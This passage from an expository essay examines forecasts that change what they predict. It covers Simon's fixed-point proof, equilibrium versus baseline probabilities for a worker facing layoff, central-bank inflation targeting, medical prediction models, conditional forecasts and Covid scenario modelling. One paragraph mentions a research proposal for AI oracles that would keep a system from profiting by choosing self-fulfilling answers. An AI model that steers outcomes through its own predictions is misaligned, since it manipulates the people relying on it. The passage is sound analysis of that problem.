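The 1954 proofs depend on continuity, and critics have doubted that Simon was justified in assuming it. A voter chooses one candidate or another, and a candidate cannot receive half a vote. In a 1998 letter to the *Times Higher Education*, the cosmologist John Barrow called Simon's argument invalid because Brouwer's theorem "simply cannot be applied to discrete systems like choices". The mathematician Karl Egil Aubert had also objected to Simon's use of continuous variables.

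In a large electorate this makes very little difference. Let n be the number of voters and f(k) the number of votes the candidate gets if a poll predicts k. Take the largest k for which f(k) is at least k. If k = n, the prediction is exactly right. Otherwise, a prediction of k + 1 would produce at most k votes. If changing the prediction by one vote never changes the result by more than m votes, then f(k) is between k and k + m, so a prediction of k is wrong by at most m votes. This error is negligible if m is a few hundred in an electorate of millions.

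It matters, then, whether a small change in the forecast can cause a large change in the outcome. This can happen with one worker who has a sharp threshold, and Barrow's objection is a good one in that case. It could also happen in an election, for example if newspapers treated 50.1% as a triumph and 49.9% as a disaster. A large group is more likely to react gradually, because its members have different thresholds.

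Aubert's second objection was that mathematics alone cannot establish facts, even facts about what is possible. He also thought the proof unnecessary, since experience already shows that published election forecasts sometimes come true. *Self-defeating predictions and the fixed-point theorem* (1982) argues similarly that Simon's proof depends mainly on "protosociological" assumptions about how people behave, rather than on mathematics. The article also rejects the view that people's reactions to social knowledge are a strange disturbance that social scientists need to correct for.

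The critics are right that no theorem can establish whether voters react continuously, but Simon only needed to refute the regress's conclusion that no public forecast can be correct once people react to it. The theorem does this by showing that if their reaction is continuous, at least one forecast is correct. Accurate forecasts of past elections would have been weaker evidence against that conclusion, since the voters may have hardly reacted to them. Simon answered his critics in 1982 and returned to the subject in *On the possibility of accurate public prediction* (1997).

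Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, extended Grunberg and Modigliani's question to a whole economy of people trading under uncertainty. He found that, even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it is based on a very narrow class of data.

Information itself can cause a sudden jump in behavior that leaves no consistent price. Suppose some traders know whether the harvest was good, and the others can only try to infer it from the price of grain. If the price differs between good and bad harvests, the others can infer which has occurred, and they change their orders. Their new orders may make the price the same in both cases. But then they can no longer infer anything, so they go back to their old orders and the prices differ again, which means no price is consistent. The traders can learn as much from a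 difference of one cent as from a difference of ten dollars, so what they know changes all at once as soon as the prices differ.

Allen and Jordan also give a simple example of an economy with no equilibrium in which traders learn from prices. They then summarise results showing that in smooth economies that meet certain further conditions, such equilibria exist generically, meaning in all but exceptional cases, and their prices reveal all the information that traders hold. So failures of the kind in the grain example may be rare. But the worker with a sharp threshold has no equilibrium probability across a wide range of losses, from 53 to 133 units.

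### How far people believe the forecast

An equilibrium probability might exist without anyone ever being able to find it. In *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, Palacio-Vera (2023) objects that Grunberg and Modigliani's model requires the forecaster to know the entire reaction function, including how far people will believe the forecast.

The correct forecast for the Threatened workers depends on how many of them believe the oracle. If they all believe her and react steeply, it is 32%. If half of them instead ignore her and carry on as usual, the reaction function becomes 0.65 − 0.75p for announcements between 20% and 40%, and the equilibrium probability rises to about 37%. An oracle who wrongly assumed that everyone believed her would announce 32%, and 41% would lose their jobs. The disbelief does help in one way, by flattening the reaction enough for repeated asking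 to converge, which it did not do when everyone believed her.

Palacio-Vera proposes a model in which the forecaster can sometimes manage without this knowledge. It contains a large number of people who each choose between two options according to what they expect the others to do. "Hermits" do the opposite of what they expect most people to do, like drivers who avoid the road they think will be crowded. "Trackers" do the same as they expect others to do, like depositors who withdraw their money because they expect a run on the bank. After each round, everyone compares the share they expected, Z, with the actual share, Y, and corrects some fraction α of the error:

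new Z = Z + α(Y − Z)

Here the listeners themselves make the same partial adjustment that took the oracle from 50% to 32% in two steps. If everyone is a hermit and corrects the whole error (α = 1), the group swings forever. If they correct only part of it, the swings die away and the group settles at a level that depends on people's incentives and no longer on the forecast. If hermits and trackers are equally common, their reactions cancel out and the group settles after one round. A forecaster who announces the level where the group will settle is therefore right in the end, even if people only half believed her.

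If everyone is a tracker, whether a forecast comes true depends only on the forecaster's credibility. Many different outcomes can then be self-sustaining, and any forecast comes true if people fully believe it but fails if they only partly believe it. In one of Palacio-Vera's examples, a forecaster announces that seven-eighths of the group will cooperate, knowing that the actual share will be half of whatever she announces. Her public forecast is false, though she privately and correctly expects seven-sixteenths to cooperate.

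Grunberg and Modigliani thought that the main difficulties in forecasting social events were those of private prediction. Palacio-Vera argues that this is true only when a significant proportion of the group are hermits. He admits that his results depend on linear reactions, on the absence of threshold effects, and on people learning from their past errors in the way he assumes. The group must also reach the level it is heading for before that level changes.

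His hermits make a weaker kind of forecast come true than the one Grunberg and Modigliani had in mind. If people only half believe the forecaster, her announcement pushes the group away from the level she named, and she is wrong in the next round and perhaps for several more. These errors may not matter for traffic, since drivers choose a route every day. But a worker who asks whether he will lose his job in the next five years will find out only once, so he cannot wait for the errors to shrink. Before she speaks, his oracle has to know how he will react, including how much he will believe her.

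## What the equilibrium probability is worth

Suppose the oracle can do all this and name a probability that will still be correct after the worker has acted on it. The LessWrong poster would have paid "a lot more" for it because "anything else seems like stale information". A commenter in the same thread (*The Value of Uncertainty Reduction*) had suggested asking instead for the baseline probability, which is the worker's risk if he acts as he would have without the oracle, and thought the oracle would then be "about as useful".

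In the original example, the baseline answer is 0% if the worker is Safe and 50% if he is Threatened. This answer is worth 7 to him. It is also stale in the poster's sense, because when he hears "50%" he makes the effort and his risk falls to 20%.

Suppose the oracle gives only equilibrium probabilities, and the worker knows this. She says "0%" if he is Safe and "20%" if he is Threatened. A Safe worker has no risk, so if he hears "20%" he can work out that he is Threatened. He makes the effort, and his risk is then 20%, as she said. His average cost is 18, the same as with the baseline answer, so the equilibrium answer is also worth 7.

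The two answers are worth the same because he learns from both that he is Threatened, which is what he needed to know. "50%" goes out of date as a forecast, but he is still Threatened after he hears it.

He has to know which kind of number he is getting. The worker who took every number at face value would carry on as usual after hearing "20%", which would make the forecast false. He could also mistake "20%" for good news because his own estimate before asking was 25%, when it is the worst answer the oracle could have given. The two baseline answers average 25%, but the two equilibrium answers average only 10%, because they already include the effort he will make only if she warns him.

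The general rule follows from Good's theorem, the proof that free information never lowers expected utility. Put two states of the world in the same group if the oracle would say the same thing in both. Let P(s) be the probability of state s, which the listener cannot change, and let c(s, a) be the expected cost of act a in that state. The answer is then worth

minₐ Σₛ P(s) c(s, a) − Σ_G minₐ Σ_{s in G} P(s) c(s, a)

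The first term is his expected cost if he chooses without asking. The second is his expected cost if he hears which group G he is in and then chooses the best act for it. The announced numbers don't appear in the formula, so two sets of announcements that group the states in the same way are worth the same, even if only one set stays true. An answer is worth most when every state has its own group. "0% or 50%" already separates Safe from Threatened, so no other announcement about his risk could be worth more than 7 to this worker.

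### The same number in two different situations

An equilibrium probability can also be worth much less than a stale one. Suppose the worker's company is about to cut jobs, and he thinks it is equally likely to choose people by lottery or by performance. If it uses a lottery, his risk of losing his job is 20% whatever he does. If it chooses by performance, his risk is 50%, or 20% if he makes an extra effort. In this example, the extra effort lowers his payoff by 14.

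Without an oracle, he makes the effort, because his expected cost is 34 if he does and 35 if he doesn't. In both situations, the only equilibrium probability is 20%. If the company is looking at performance, a forecast of 50% would be false because it would prompt him to make the effort.

| | Company draws lots | Company looks at performance | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No oracle | Effort, 34 | Effort, 34 | 34 |
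| Equilibrium answer | Hears "20%", effort, 34 | Hears "20%", effort, 34 | 34 |
| Baseline answer | Hears "20%", carries on, 20 | Hears "50%", effort, 34 | 27 |

The equilibrium answer is worth nothing, although it is always true. The baseline answer ends up false half the time, but it is worth 7 because it saves him a pointless effort when the company draws lots.

The equilibrium answer is no better at other effort costs. If effort cost between 15 and 30, he would not make the effort after hearing an uninformative "20%", and there would be no equilibrium probability when the company looks at performance. If effort cost more than 30, "50%" would be an equilibrium and he could infer from it how the company was choosing, but effort would cost too much for him to act on that information.

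An oracle who answers with certainty can be nearly as unhelpful. The worker from the discussion of mapping variables has a 75% chance of keeping his job either way, a 15% chance that only effort will save it and a 10% chance of losing it either way. Effort again costs 16, and losing the job costs 100. Suppose the oracle says "you will keep your job" whenever that prediction would come true if she made it. A worker who hears this has a one in six chance of needing the effort, which is just enough to make it worthwhile, so he makes it and keeps his job. If she says "you will lose your job", he knows that effort is useless and makes none. His expected cost is 0.9 × 16 + 0.1 × 100 = 24.4, compared with 25 if he doesn't ask. Her answer is therefore worth 0.6 to him, whereas knowing which of the three cases he was in was worth 12.6.

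The poster's preference is right in the opposite case, where the baseline risk is the same in both situations and effort helps in only one. Suppose everything is as before, except that the company would dismiss half its workers if it drew lots, so his risk would then be 50% whatever he did. The baseline answer is now always "50%", which is worth nothing because he makes the effort with or without it, at an expected cost of 49. The oracle's equilibrium answer can be "20%" if the company looks at performance and "50%" if it draws lots. ("50%" would come true in both situations if he took it as a reason to give up, so assume she says "20%" where she can.) He then makes the effort only when it helps, which lowers his expected cost to 42, so the equilibrium answer is worth 7.

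### Share prices and inflation forecasts

Financial markets have the same difficulty, because traders allow for how other people will react to a price. *Market-Based Corrective Actions* (Bond, Goldstein and Prescott, 2009) considers a board of directors that looks at the company's share price when deciding whether to replace the chief executive. A moderate price might mean that he is bad and traders expect the board to replace him, or that he is mediocre but not bad enough to replace. The price correctly forecasts the company's value in both cases, but the board can't tell from it what to do. Goldstein gave the example of Citibank to Knowledge at Wharton. A very low price would give regulators a reason to intervene, but the price might go up if traders expect them to do so.

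In the model that Bond and colleagues analyse, traders know the company's condition perfectly, and what the board can learn from them depends on how precise its own information is. If that information is fairly precise, the board can tell the two meanings of a moderate price apart and act as it would if it knew everything. If it is less precise, the board may misread the price and intervene too much or too little, and if it is poor, the board cannot carry out its preferred policy at all. The problem disappears if intervention lowers the price, as when a regulator sells off a bank's assets cheaply to pay depositors, because a worse condition then always means a lower price. *The informational content of prices when policy makers react to financial markets* (Siemroth, 2018) adds that prices may fail to reveal what traders know if revealing it would lead to a policy response that hurts them.

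Central banks face an even worse version. Woodford (1994), in *Nonstandard Indicators for Monetary Policy*, asks what would happen if a central bank simply responded to the best available inflation forecast. In his model, inflation is

s + u + ε

where s is the underlying pressure on prices, u is the effect of the bank's policy and ε is unpredictable. A private forecaster can see s, but the bank sees only her forecast f. If the bank reduces inflation by λ points for every point she forecasts, her forecast will be correct on average only if f = s − λf, or

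f = s / (1 + λ)

Suppose the underlying pressure is 4% and λ is 1. The forecaster predicts 2%, the bank takes off 2 points, and inflation is 2%, as predicted. But the bank would like to remove all 4 points. Since the pressure is always twice the forecast, λ should have been 2. If the bank raises λ to 2, the correct forecast falls to 1.33%, a third of the pressure, and λ should now be 3. The ideal λ is always 1 higher than the current one, so there is no equilibrium in which the bank makes the best use of the forecast. An enormous λ would remove nearly all the pressure, but Woodford thinks this unattractive because it would give the forecaster extreme power over the economy.

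If the bank could observe s directly, it could set u = −s and remove the pressure completely. Woodford therefore prefers indicators that track the causes of inflation, even when the bank prevents inflation, over indicators that track people's expectations of it. Many supporters of the new indicators had preferred measures of expectations. Woodford also warns against judging an indicator by how well it has predicted inflation. If the bank has been responding perfectly to s, s will be uncorrelated with inflation, and a statistician might advise the bank to ignore it.

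Bernanke and Woodford (1997), in *Inflation Forecasts and Monetary Policy*, similarly found in a fuller model of the economy that strictly targeting private forecasts is typically inconsistent with any equilibrium. They concluded that central banks need an explicit model of how the economy works.

### Forecasts that go out of date because they helped

If someone uses a baseline forecast to prevent the thing it predicts, the forecast should become less accurate. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) prove a version of this for medicine. Suppose a model's probabilities were correct for past patients and remain correct after doctors start using them to decide whom to treat. Then for every type of patient, either the treatment did not change or the change made no difference, so the model was useless for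 treatment decisions.

The worker example shows why. A model based on people who carried on as usual would give Threatened workers a 50% risk. Once these workers hear this forecast and make the effort, only 20% lose their jobs. The forecast is then 30 percentage points too high, because the warning saved the jobs of 30% of them. The equilibrium probability of 20% is not a counterexample to the theorem, because it was not correct for the workers in the old records.

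A forecast that proves accurate may even have done harm. In a hypothetical example from van Amsterdam and colleagues, a hospital wants to give palliative radiotherapy to fewer end-stage cancer patients because of its side effects. It decides to treat only those expected to live longest, using a model that predicts survival from how fast the tumour is growing. Patients with fast-growing tumours tend to die sooner, so the hospital stops treating them. But radiotherapy helped these patients most, because fast-growing tumours respond better to it. Without it they die even sooner, so the model separates the two groups more sharply than before and would look successful to anyone who checked only how well it ranked patients by risk.

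These results assume a simple setting, in which patients differ in one yes-or-no feature and the hospital previously treated either everyone or no one. A fall in accuracy doesn't prove that the model helps, since the model may just be bad. The paper recommends a trial that gives the model to randomly chosen caregivers and compares their patients' outcomes with those of other caregivers' patients.

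### When hearing the answer does harm

In the examples so far, the oracle's answer affected the worker's risk only through his choice about effort. The answer might also affect his risk directly. Suppose that hearing he is Threatened worries him so much that he sleeps badly and makes mistakes, which adds d percentage points to his risk whether or not he makes the effort.

In the original example, with effort at 16, he still makes the effort when Threatened, at an expected cost of 36 + d. His average cost if he asks is half of that, or 18 + d/2. It is 25 if he doesn't ask, so the answer is worth

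25 − (18 + d/2) = 7 − d/2

If worry adds 10 points to his risk, the answer is worth 2. If it adds more than 14, the answer has negative value, and he should refuse it even if it is free.

The oracle can't fix this by taking his worry into account. If d is 20, she can announce 40%, which is his risk once he has heard her, worried and made the effort. Her forecast is then an equilibrium probability, but he is still 3 units worse off on average than if he hadn't asked.

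This doesn't contradict Good's theorem, which assumes that finding out leaves the relevant facts alone. Skyrms makes the assumption precise in a more general version of the theorem. Write K for the state of the world, A for the act, C for the consequence and e for the answer. The theorem holds if

U(C & A & K & e) = U(C & A & K)

Pr(C | A & K & e) = Pr(C | A & K)

The first condition is that hearing the answer doesn't change how good or bad any outcome is. The second is that it doesn't change the chance of an outcome for a given act in a given state. Worry breaks the second condition, because a warning raises the risk for a Threatened worker who makes the effort from 20% to 20% + d. If worry made him miserable without affecting his work, it would break the first condition, and misery equivalent to d units of cost would lower the value of the answer by the same d/2.

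His decision to make the effort breaks neither condition, since effort is one of the acts A. A forecast can therefore be completely self-defeating without contradicting the theorem. Free information can be harmful only through the direct effect of hearing it, and experiments are needed to measure how large that effect is for real people.

### Preventing and preparing

A person can respond to a warning by trying to prevent the outcome or by preparing for it. *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality* (2020) contrasts the two using an umbrella. Taking one doesn't change whether it rains, only whether you get wet if it does. In a typical causal problem, such as whether to take a drug, the act changes the chance of the outcome itself. For the worker, extra effort can help prevent the loss of his job, and savings can help him prepare for it.

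*The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2023) credits Kleinberg and colleagues with introducing the term "prediction policy problems" in 2015, for policy questions that need only a good prediction and do not directly require an estimate of cause and effect. *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning* (2025) states the key assumption that someone who knew the true outcome would know enough to choose the best action. This assumption fails when the action changes the outcome, because there is then no single true outcome to know beforehand. In *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), Liu, Raji and colleagues complain that courts, hospitals and schools often rely on risk scores that developers tested for accuracy, even though the scores were meant to improve people's lives.

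One participant in the LessWrong thread suggested a question whose answer is useful only for preparing. An expatriate whose visa renewal depends on a lottery can't influence the draw, but can save more or look for a job elsewhere. The baseline and equilibrium probabilities are therefore the same, and acting on the forecast doesn't make it out of date.

The commenter who priced the oracle's answers made a similar distinction. He offered about a month's pay for a warning that could prevent a spell of unemployment, and about two weeks' pay for a warning of unemployment that he could prepare for but not prevent.

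The month's pay he offered looks high on his own figures. He guessed that finding a comparable job without warning would take three months, and he had a 25% chance of needing to, so he could expect to lose about three weeks' pay if he never asked. Even a perfect warning that let him avoid every day of unemployment would save him only that much on average. Offering a month's pay might still be reasonable if a sudden loss of income would hurt him more than the missing pay suggests, for example because he has few savings.

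His estimate for the income question started from the simplified case with two possible incomes, one standard deviation, S, above and below his original estimate. If the higher income has probability q, the standard deviation is 2S√(q(1 − q)), which falls to half of S when q is 93.3% or 6.7%. Good news raises expected income by 0.866S, and bad news leaves it unchanged because he switches plans. The average gain is therefore 0.433S, or about 1.3 years' income.

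The commenter suspected that his simplifications had inflated this figure, and the two-income assumption did so somewhat. If the new estimate is normally distributed instead, as the poster implied, the same reasoning gives about 0.35S, or roughly one year's income.

The second plan matters more. He called it optimistic to assume that it would be as good as the first plan had seemed before he asked. If it is worse by an amount b, the answer is worth 0.433S − b/2. To bring this down to his final guess of 0.1S, or about four months' income, b would have to be about two years' income. That is a large gap between two plans for the same ten years, so he must have lowered his estimate mainly for his other reason, that a low forecast doesn't tell you which part of your plan is to blame. Any single number used for prevention has this weakness.

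His figure of two months' income for someone who could only prepare is half of this. He said the halving was a guess based on the job question, so the two answers are not independent evidence that preparing is worth half as much as preventing.

### Who needs a number that stays true

Equilibrium probabilities are most useful to people who care about the outcome but can't control it. Faust and Leeper, economists writing about how central banks should communicate, imagine a bus passenger who asks the driver for an unconditional forecast of when they will arrive. Because he isn't driving, he wants a time that already allows for whatever the driver will do, and he has no use for a list of what would happen at different speeds. The driver replies that passengers might hold her to the forecast, which could make it hard for her to respond properly to changes on the road.

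An employment office is in the same position as the passenger. Suppose it serves 1,000 workers like the one in the original example, half of them Threatened, and the oracle has told each worker his situation. The Threatened workers make the effort, and about 100 people lose their jobs. An office planning with baseline probabilities would prepare for 250. The equilibrium answer of 20% was worthless to the worker in the example where the company either draws lots or looks at performance, but the office needs it to predict 200 claims from every 1,000 such workers.

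The office must also know who else has heard the forecast. If the oracle told only the office, the workers in the original example would all carry on as usual and 250 would lose their jobs. The office should plan with the number that matches what the workers know.

The worker can use an equilibrium probability too, to budget for the risk that remains after his effort. Suppose he could move to a cheaper flat, which would make him 11 units worse off but reduce the harm of losing his job from 100 to 60. Moving is worthwhile only if his risk is above 27.5%. If he plans around a forecast of 50%, he will move. But he will also make the effort, which lowers his risk to 20%, so moving will reduce his expected harm by only 8 units. Relying on the outdated 50% therefore leaves him 3 units worse off on average than if he had stayed.

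He could avoid this mistake by working out that effort will cut his risk from 50% to 20%. If he knows that, the equilibrium probability only saves him a subtraction. If he intends to make the effort but has no idea how much it will help, hearing "20%" instead of "50%" saves him the 3 units whenever he is Threatened, which is worth an extra 1.5 units in expectation before he asks.

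## Asking for a separate forecast for each action

The worker can avoid the loop by asking the oracle for both his risk of losing his job if he carries on as usual and his risk if he makes the extra effort. If he is Threatened, she answers "50% and 20%". He makes the effort, and his risk is 20%, as she said. If he had carried on as usual, it would have been 50%, also as she said. Her answer affects which number applies to him but doesn't change either number.

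A list like this, with one probability for each action, is a conditional forecast. The oracle can give one without knowing how the worker will react or how much he will believe her, so she doesn't need to find a fixed point. She can give a correct pair of probabilities even to the worker with the sharp threshold, for whom any single probability was wrong.

### A target that stays put

Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, make this precise. Let Y be the outcome, A the action and F the forecast, and let do(F) mean that someone announces F. The target, Y given A, is forecast-invariant if

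P(Y | A, do(F)) = P(Y | A) for every forecast F

Once you know the action, knowing what the forecaster announced doesn't change the probability of the outcome, so P(Y | A) is the only correct conditional forecast.

In their example, policy makers impose social distancing if the announced probability of a large Covid outbreak is above one half. Distancing always prevents the outbreak, and without it there always is one. The true probability is therefore 0 if the forecaster announces more than one half and 1 otherwise, so no single number is correct. But she can announce that an outbreak is certain without distancing and impossible with it. The policy makers then choose distancing because it has the lower probability of an outbreak, no outbreak follows, and both of her statements are true.

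Theorem 1 in the same paper shows when a forecaster can rely on this. Suppose she knows which things can affect which, but not how strongly or in what direction. A correct conditional forecast is then guaranteed to exist if and only if every route from the forecast to the outcome goes through the action.

The proof of the second part uses a perverse reaction. Suppose the forecast affects the event through the route that bypasses the action, so that the event has a probability of 20% if the forecast contains the number 50%, and 50% if it doesn't. A forecast that contains 50% is then wrong about the action it gives that number to, and any other forecast is wrong about every action. Real reactions may be much milder, and a correct conditional forecast may then exist despite the extra route, but the forecaster can't infer this just from knowing which things affect which.

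The theorem also assumes that no hidden factor influences both the action and the outcome. Boeken and colleagues admit that forecast-invariance "may be hard to motivate" in practice.

### What the pair is worth

The equilibrium probability was worthless to the worker in one earlier example, and the baseline probability was worthless in another. Now suppose he can't rule out either kind of case. He thinks the company is equally likely to dismiss a fifth of its workers by lottery, dismiss half by lottery, or choose whom to dismiss based on performance. He counts effort as a loss of 14 units and losing the job as a loss of 100.

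| | Risk if he carries on | Risk with effort | Equilibrium probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery, a fifth dismissed | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Lottery, half dismissed | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Chosen by performance | 50% | 20% | 20% |

The baseline probability (the first column) doesn't distinguish the second row from the third, and the equilibrium probability doesn't distinguish the first from the third. Either number on its own lowers his expected cost from 40 to about 39.3, so it is worth about 0.7. The pair is different in every row, so having both lets him make the effort only when it helps. That lowers his expected cost to about 34.7, so the pair is worth about 5.3.

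A pair of forecasts, one for each action, is worth at least as much to him as any other information about his risks, because his expected cost depends only on his action and his risk given that action. Knowing the mapping variable, which specifies the outcome each action would lead to, can be worth more, because the forecasts give him only the probabilities of those outcomes.

### Climate scenarios

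Climate projections, which Boeken and colleagues use as an example, are probably the best-known conditional forecasts. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a United Nations body, reports how warm the world would become under several scenarios for future emissions. According to the World Bank's climate portal, such projections differ from predictions because they depend on assumptions that may not come true.

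Forecast-invariance is plausible here, because a report can change the temperature only by changing what people do. But the scenarios would have to cover every relevant action people might take. If governments responded to the projections by reflecting sunlight away from the Earth, a forecast conditional only on emissions would be wrong.

People's reactions to projections can change which scenarios are plausible. Van Vuuren (2026) describes the new set of scenarios that climate modellers will use, with high, medium and low levels of climate change. The highest emissions scenario is lower than in earlier sets, according to the World Climate Research Programme's *CMIP7 scenarios explainer*. A forum post, *CMIP7 emissions scenarios out for IPCC AR7*, attributes much of the change to climate policy and cheaper technology. If earlier projections helped to bring about those policies, they made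 their worst scenarios less likely, but that doesn't make them wrong about how much warming those emissions would have caused.

### When hearing the forecast changes more than the choice

The worry that made the worker sleep badly affects his risk without changing his action. If the worry adds 10 percentage points under either action, the forecasts "50% and 20%" are wrong. The oracle can correct them by announcing "60% and 30%", provided that he worries equally whichever numbers he hears.

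This correction isn't always possible. Suppose instead that he grows complacent if he hears that effort would reduce his risk to 25% or less. He still puts in the extra hours, but he works carelessly and his risk is 30%. If he hears a higher number, he works carefully and his risk is 20%. The oracle then has no correct number to give for effort, for the same reason she had no correct single number for the worker with the sharp threshold.

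She can solve this by describing his actions more finely and giving him three numbers: 50% if he carries on, 30% if he makes a careless effort and 20% if he makes a careful one. These are all correct whatever he does after hearing them. A conditional forecast can include any number of conditions, and it becomes forecast-invariant once they block every route by which the forecast could affect the outcome.

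But the worker can't choose all of these conditions. The forecast "Your risk is 20% if you make the effort and sleep well" may be true, but it is of little use to him if hearing it keeps him awake.

### Overtime and the people who do it

A conditional forecast can also mislead someone who mistakes a correlation for the effect of an action. Suppose a company has 500 Threatened workers and 500 Safe ones. Many of the Threatened workers have heard rumours, so 80% of them work overtime, compared with 20% of the Safe workers. Overtime is the extra effort described earlier, and it cuts a Threatened worker's risk from 50% to 20%.

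| | Threatened | Safe | Lose their jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overtime | 400 | 100 | 80 of 500 (16%) |
| No overtime | 100 | 400 | 50 of 500 (10%) |

The workers who put in overtime lose their jobs more often because most of them were already Threatened. Overtime never hurts anyone, and it helps every Threatened worker.

"Your risk if you work overtime" can mean the probability that a worker loses their job given that they work overtime, P(loss | overtime), which is 16%. It can also mean the probability if something made them work overtime whatever their situation, P(loss | do(overtime)). If all 1,000 worked overtime, 100 would lose their jobs, or 10%. If nobody worked overtime, 250 would lose their jobs, or 25%. A worker who has heard no rumours and is deciding whether to work overtime needs these last two probabilities.

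The mistake can raise his expected cost. Suppose overtime costs him 10 units. If he believes the company's records, he sees no reason to do it, and his expected cost is 25. If he knew its real effect, he would do it, and his expected cost would be 20.

The numbers in the records aren't forecast-invariant either. Suppose the company publishes them, and half the people working overtime in each group stop. The risk among those still working overtime remains 16%, but the risk among those who don't work overtime rises from 10% to 20%, because 300 of those 750 workers are now Threatened. Publishing the numbers has changed one of them by changing which workers it covers, even though overtime is as effective as before.

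The forecaster can avoid the problem by giving a separate pair for each group: 50% and 20% for Threatened workers, and 0% and 0% for Safe ones. Boeken and colleagues extend their theorem to forecasts like these, which also take into account facts the forecaster can observe. An oracle who knows everything about the worker can always give separate pairs, but a real forecaster may not know which workers have heard rumours, or even that there are rumours.

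### Forecasts for actions nobody took

Even a forecaster who meets all these conditions is hard to check, because the worker takes only one of the actions. Suppose an adviser tells a worker that his risk of losing his job is 50% without the effort and 20% with it, when the company is drawing lots and the risk is 20% either way. If 1,000 workers get this advice and make the effort, about 200 lose their jobs. The adviser's record looks excellent, even though the effort did not reduce anyone's risk.

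Boeken and colleagues call a forecast like this observationally correct, because it is right about every action that people might take after hearing it. It isn't counterfactually correct, because it is wrong about an action that nobody takes. Such errors make it difficult to pay forecasters for honest conditional forecasts.

The obvious remedy is to have some workers take each action. If the company picked 100 workers at random to carry on as usual, the adviser's first number would soon turn out to be wrong. Random selection would also remove the overtime problem, because the two groups would contain similar shares of Threatened workers. But if the adviser were right, about 30 of the 100 would lose jobs that effort would have saved.

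The same difficulty arose with Covid projections in the United States. From early 2021, the COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub asked teams of modellers what would happen over the following months under several scenarios, usually four. Howerton, Contamin and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response*, compared 14 rounds of these projections with what happened. They first had to find the weeks in which a scenario's assumptions had been close enough to reality. Only 31% of weeks qualified, counting each week of each scenario separately.

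The figure was bound to be low, since most of the four scenarios had to be wrong about something. But the modellers also left out conditions that turned out to matter. In seven of the 14 rounds, a new variant they hadn't anticipated became dominant, on average 22 weeks into the projection.

Howerton and colleagues point out that someone deciding on an intervention mainly needs to know how outcomes would differ with and without it. Two rounds of projections informed the decision to recommend new boosters to a wide range of ages from September 2022. After that, nobody could observe the same autumn without the recommendation. The evaluation doesn't assess how accurately the models projected such differences. Good projections for the scenario that came true are some evidence that the models were sound, but a model could predict that scenario well and still be wrong about how much the boosters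 helped.

### Forecasting only a week or two ahead

Some epidemic forecasters dealt with the loop by keeping to short horizons. In *A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland*, Bracher, Wolffram and colleagues (2021) collected forecasts from 13 teams over ten weeks in late 2020, while both countries were tightening restrictions. The teams forecast up to four weeks ahead, but the evaluation concentrated on the first two weeks because restrictions nobody yet knew about would affect them less.

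Over a short horizon, a forecast can hardly change the outcome it predicts. Many of the people who will test positive next week have already caught the virus, so a forecast published today can't do much to change their number. Deaths lag infections by longer than positive tests do, and several models beat a simple baseline for deaths up to three or even four weeks ahead. For cases more than a week or two ahead, almost no model did meaningfully better than assuming that each week would be the same as the last. In early November many models predicted too many German cases, probably because a partial lockdown and new testing rules had slowed the rise in reported cases.

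*SL-BiLEM* (2026), a paper on epidemic models that include people's behaviour, points out that patterns learned from earlier data stop holding when governments announce new restrictions, which is also when accurate predictions matter most. Models that include the public's reaction can in principle forecast further ahead. Their task is like the oracle's search for an equilibrium probability, but often nobody has checked how well they perform it. *Epidemic Forecasting and Behavioral Response Estimation with a Behavior-Coupled SEIR Model* (2026) cites a review of Covid models of this kind, in which only 25% of the studies compared forecasts with observed data.

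Short-term forecasts help people prepare for outcomes more than prevent them. A hospital, for example, can use a two-week forecast to find more beds. The worker could ask whether he will lose his job by Friday. If the company has already drawn up its list, the oracle can answer without affecting the outcome, but it is also too late for extra effort to save his job. If he asks early enough for effort to help, his reaction to a single forecast can make it wrong.

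### Asking what would have happened if you had never read the answer

Another way to avoid the loop is to ask how likely the event would be if nobody ever read the answer. Some researchers have proposed this for AI systems that only answer questions, so that the system couldn't gain by choosing a self-fulfilling answer. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that the question "describes the wrong world". People who ask it expect to read the answer, and once they have, they know the assumption that nobody would read it is false. If the outcome depends on what they believe, the answer gives the event's probability in a situation they were never in.

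The objection is right if you want to know what will happen, but it is weaker if you are deciding what to do. Suppose the oracle tells a Threatened worker that his risk would be 50% if he never read her answer. He has now read it, but he can still carry on as usual, and his risk is then 50% as long as the answer affects him only through his choice. That is the first number in his conditional forecast, and he needs it to decide whether to avoid the risk.

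The commenter who suggested the baseline question in *The Value of Uncertainty Reduction* gave the example of an oracle who forecasts your income. If her figure is depressingly low, you probably won't get the promotion you hoped for, which is a reason to consider looking for a job elsewhere. You may then earn more than she forecast, because her answer helped you decide what to do.

Climate researchers have used baselines in the same way. The IPCC (2014) glossary describes baseline scenarios as counterfactual constructions rather than predictions. They show what emissions would be without further climate policy, and researchers typically compare them with scenarios in which governments do more. A baseline is most useful in a comparison like this, because on its own it doesn't show whether acting would help.

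Heitzig's objection is strongest when other people also read the answer. In his example, a startup founder asks how likely her company is to succeed, knowing that her investors will see the answer too. Suppose the oracle gives the chance of success if nobody read the answer, which is 40%, and this frightens the investors into withdrawing their money. Even if the founder carries on as planned, her chance is no longer 40%, and she can't restore it on her own. A conditional forecast would have to cover the investors' possible actions as well as hers. A single number would have to account for the investors reading it.

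## When several answers would come true, and how forecasters are paid

The startup founder has another problem: more than one answer to her question would come true. In Heitzig's example, her company has a 40% chance of success if the oracle gives no answer. If the oracle announces 10%, investors leave, people work less hard, and the chance falls to 10%. If it announces 90%, investment and effort increase, and the chance rises to 90%. An announcement of 80% would also come true, but precariously.

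All three numbers are equilibrium probabilities, so knowing more about the company would not help the oracle choose among them. The number it chooses also determines whether the company is likely to succeed.

A worker can be in the same position. Suppose a Threatened worker gives up if he hears that his risk is 50% but makes the effort if he hears that it is 20%. Either answer would come true if he heard it. His expected cost is 50 after the first and 36 after the second, so a truthful oracle can leave him 14 units worse off by answering 50% instead of 20%.

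### Where repeated asking leads

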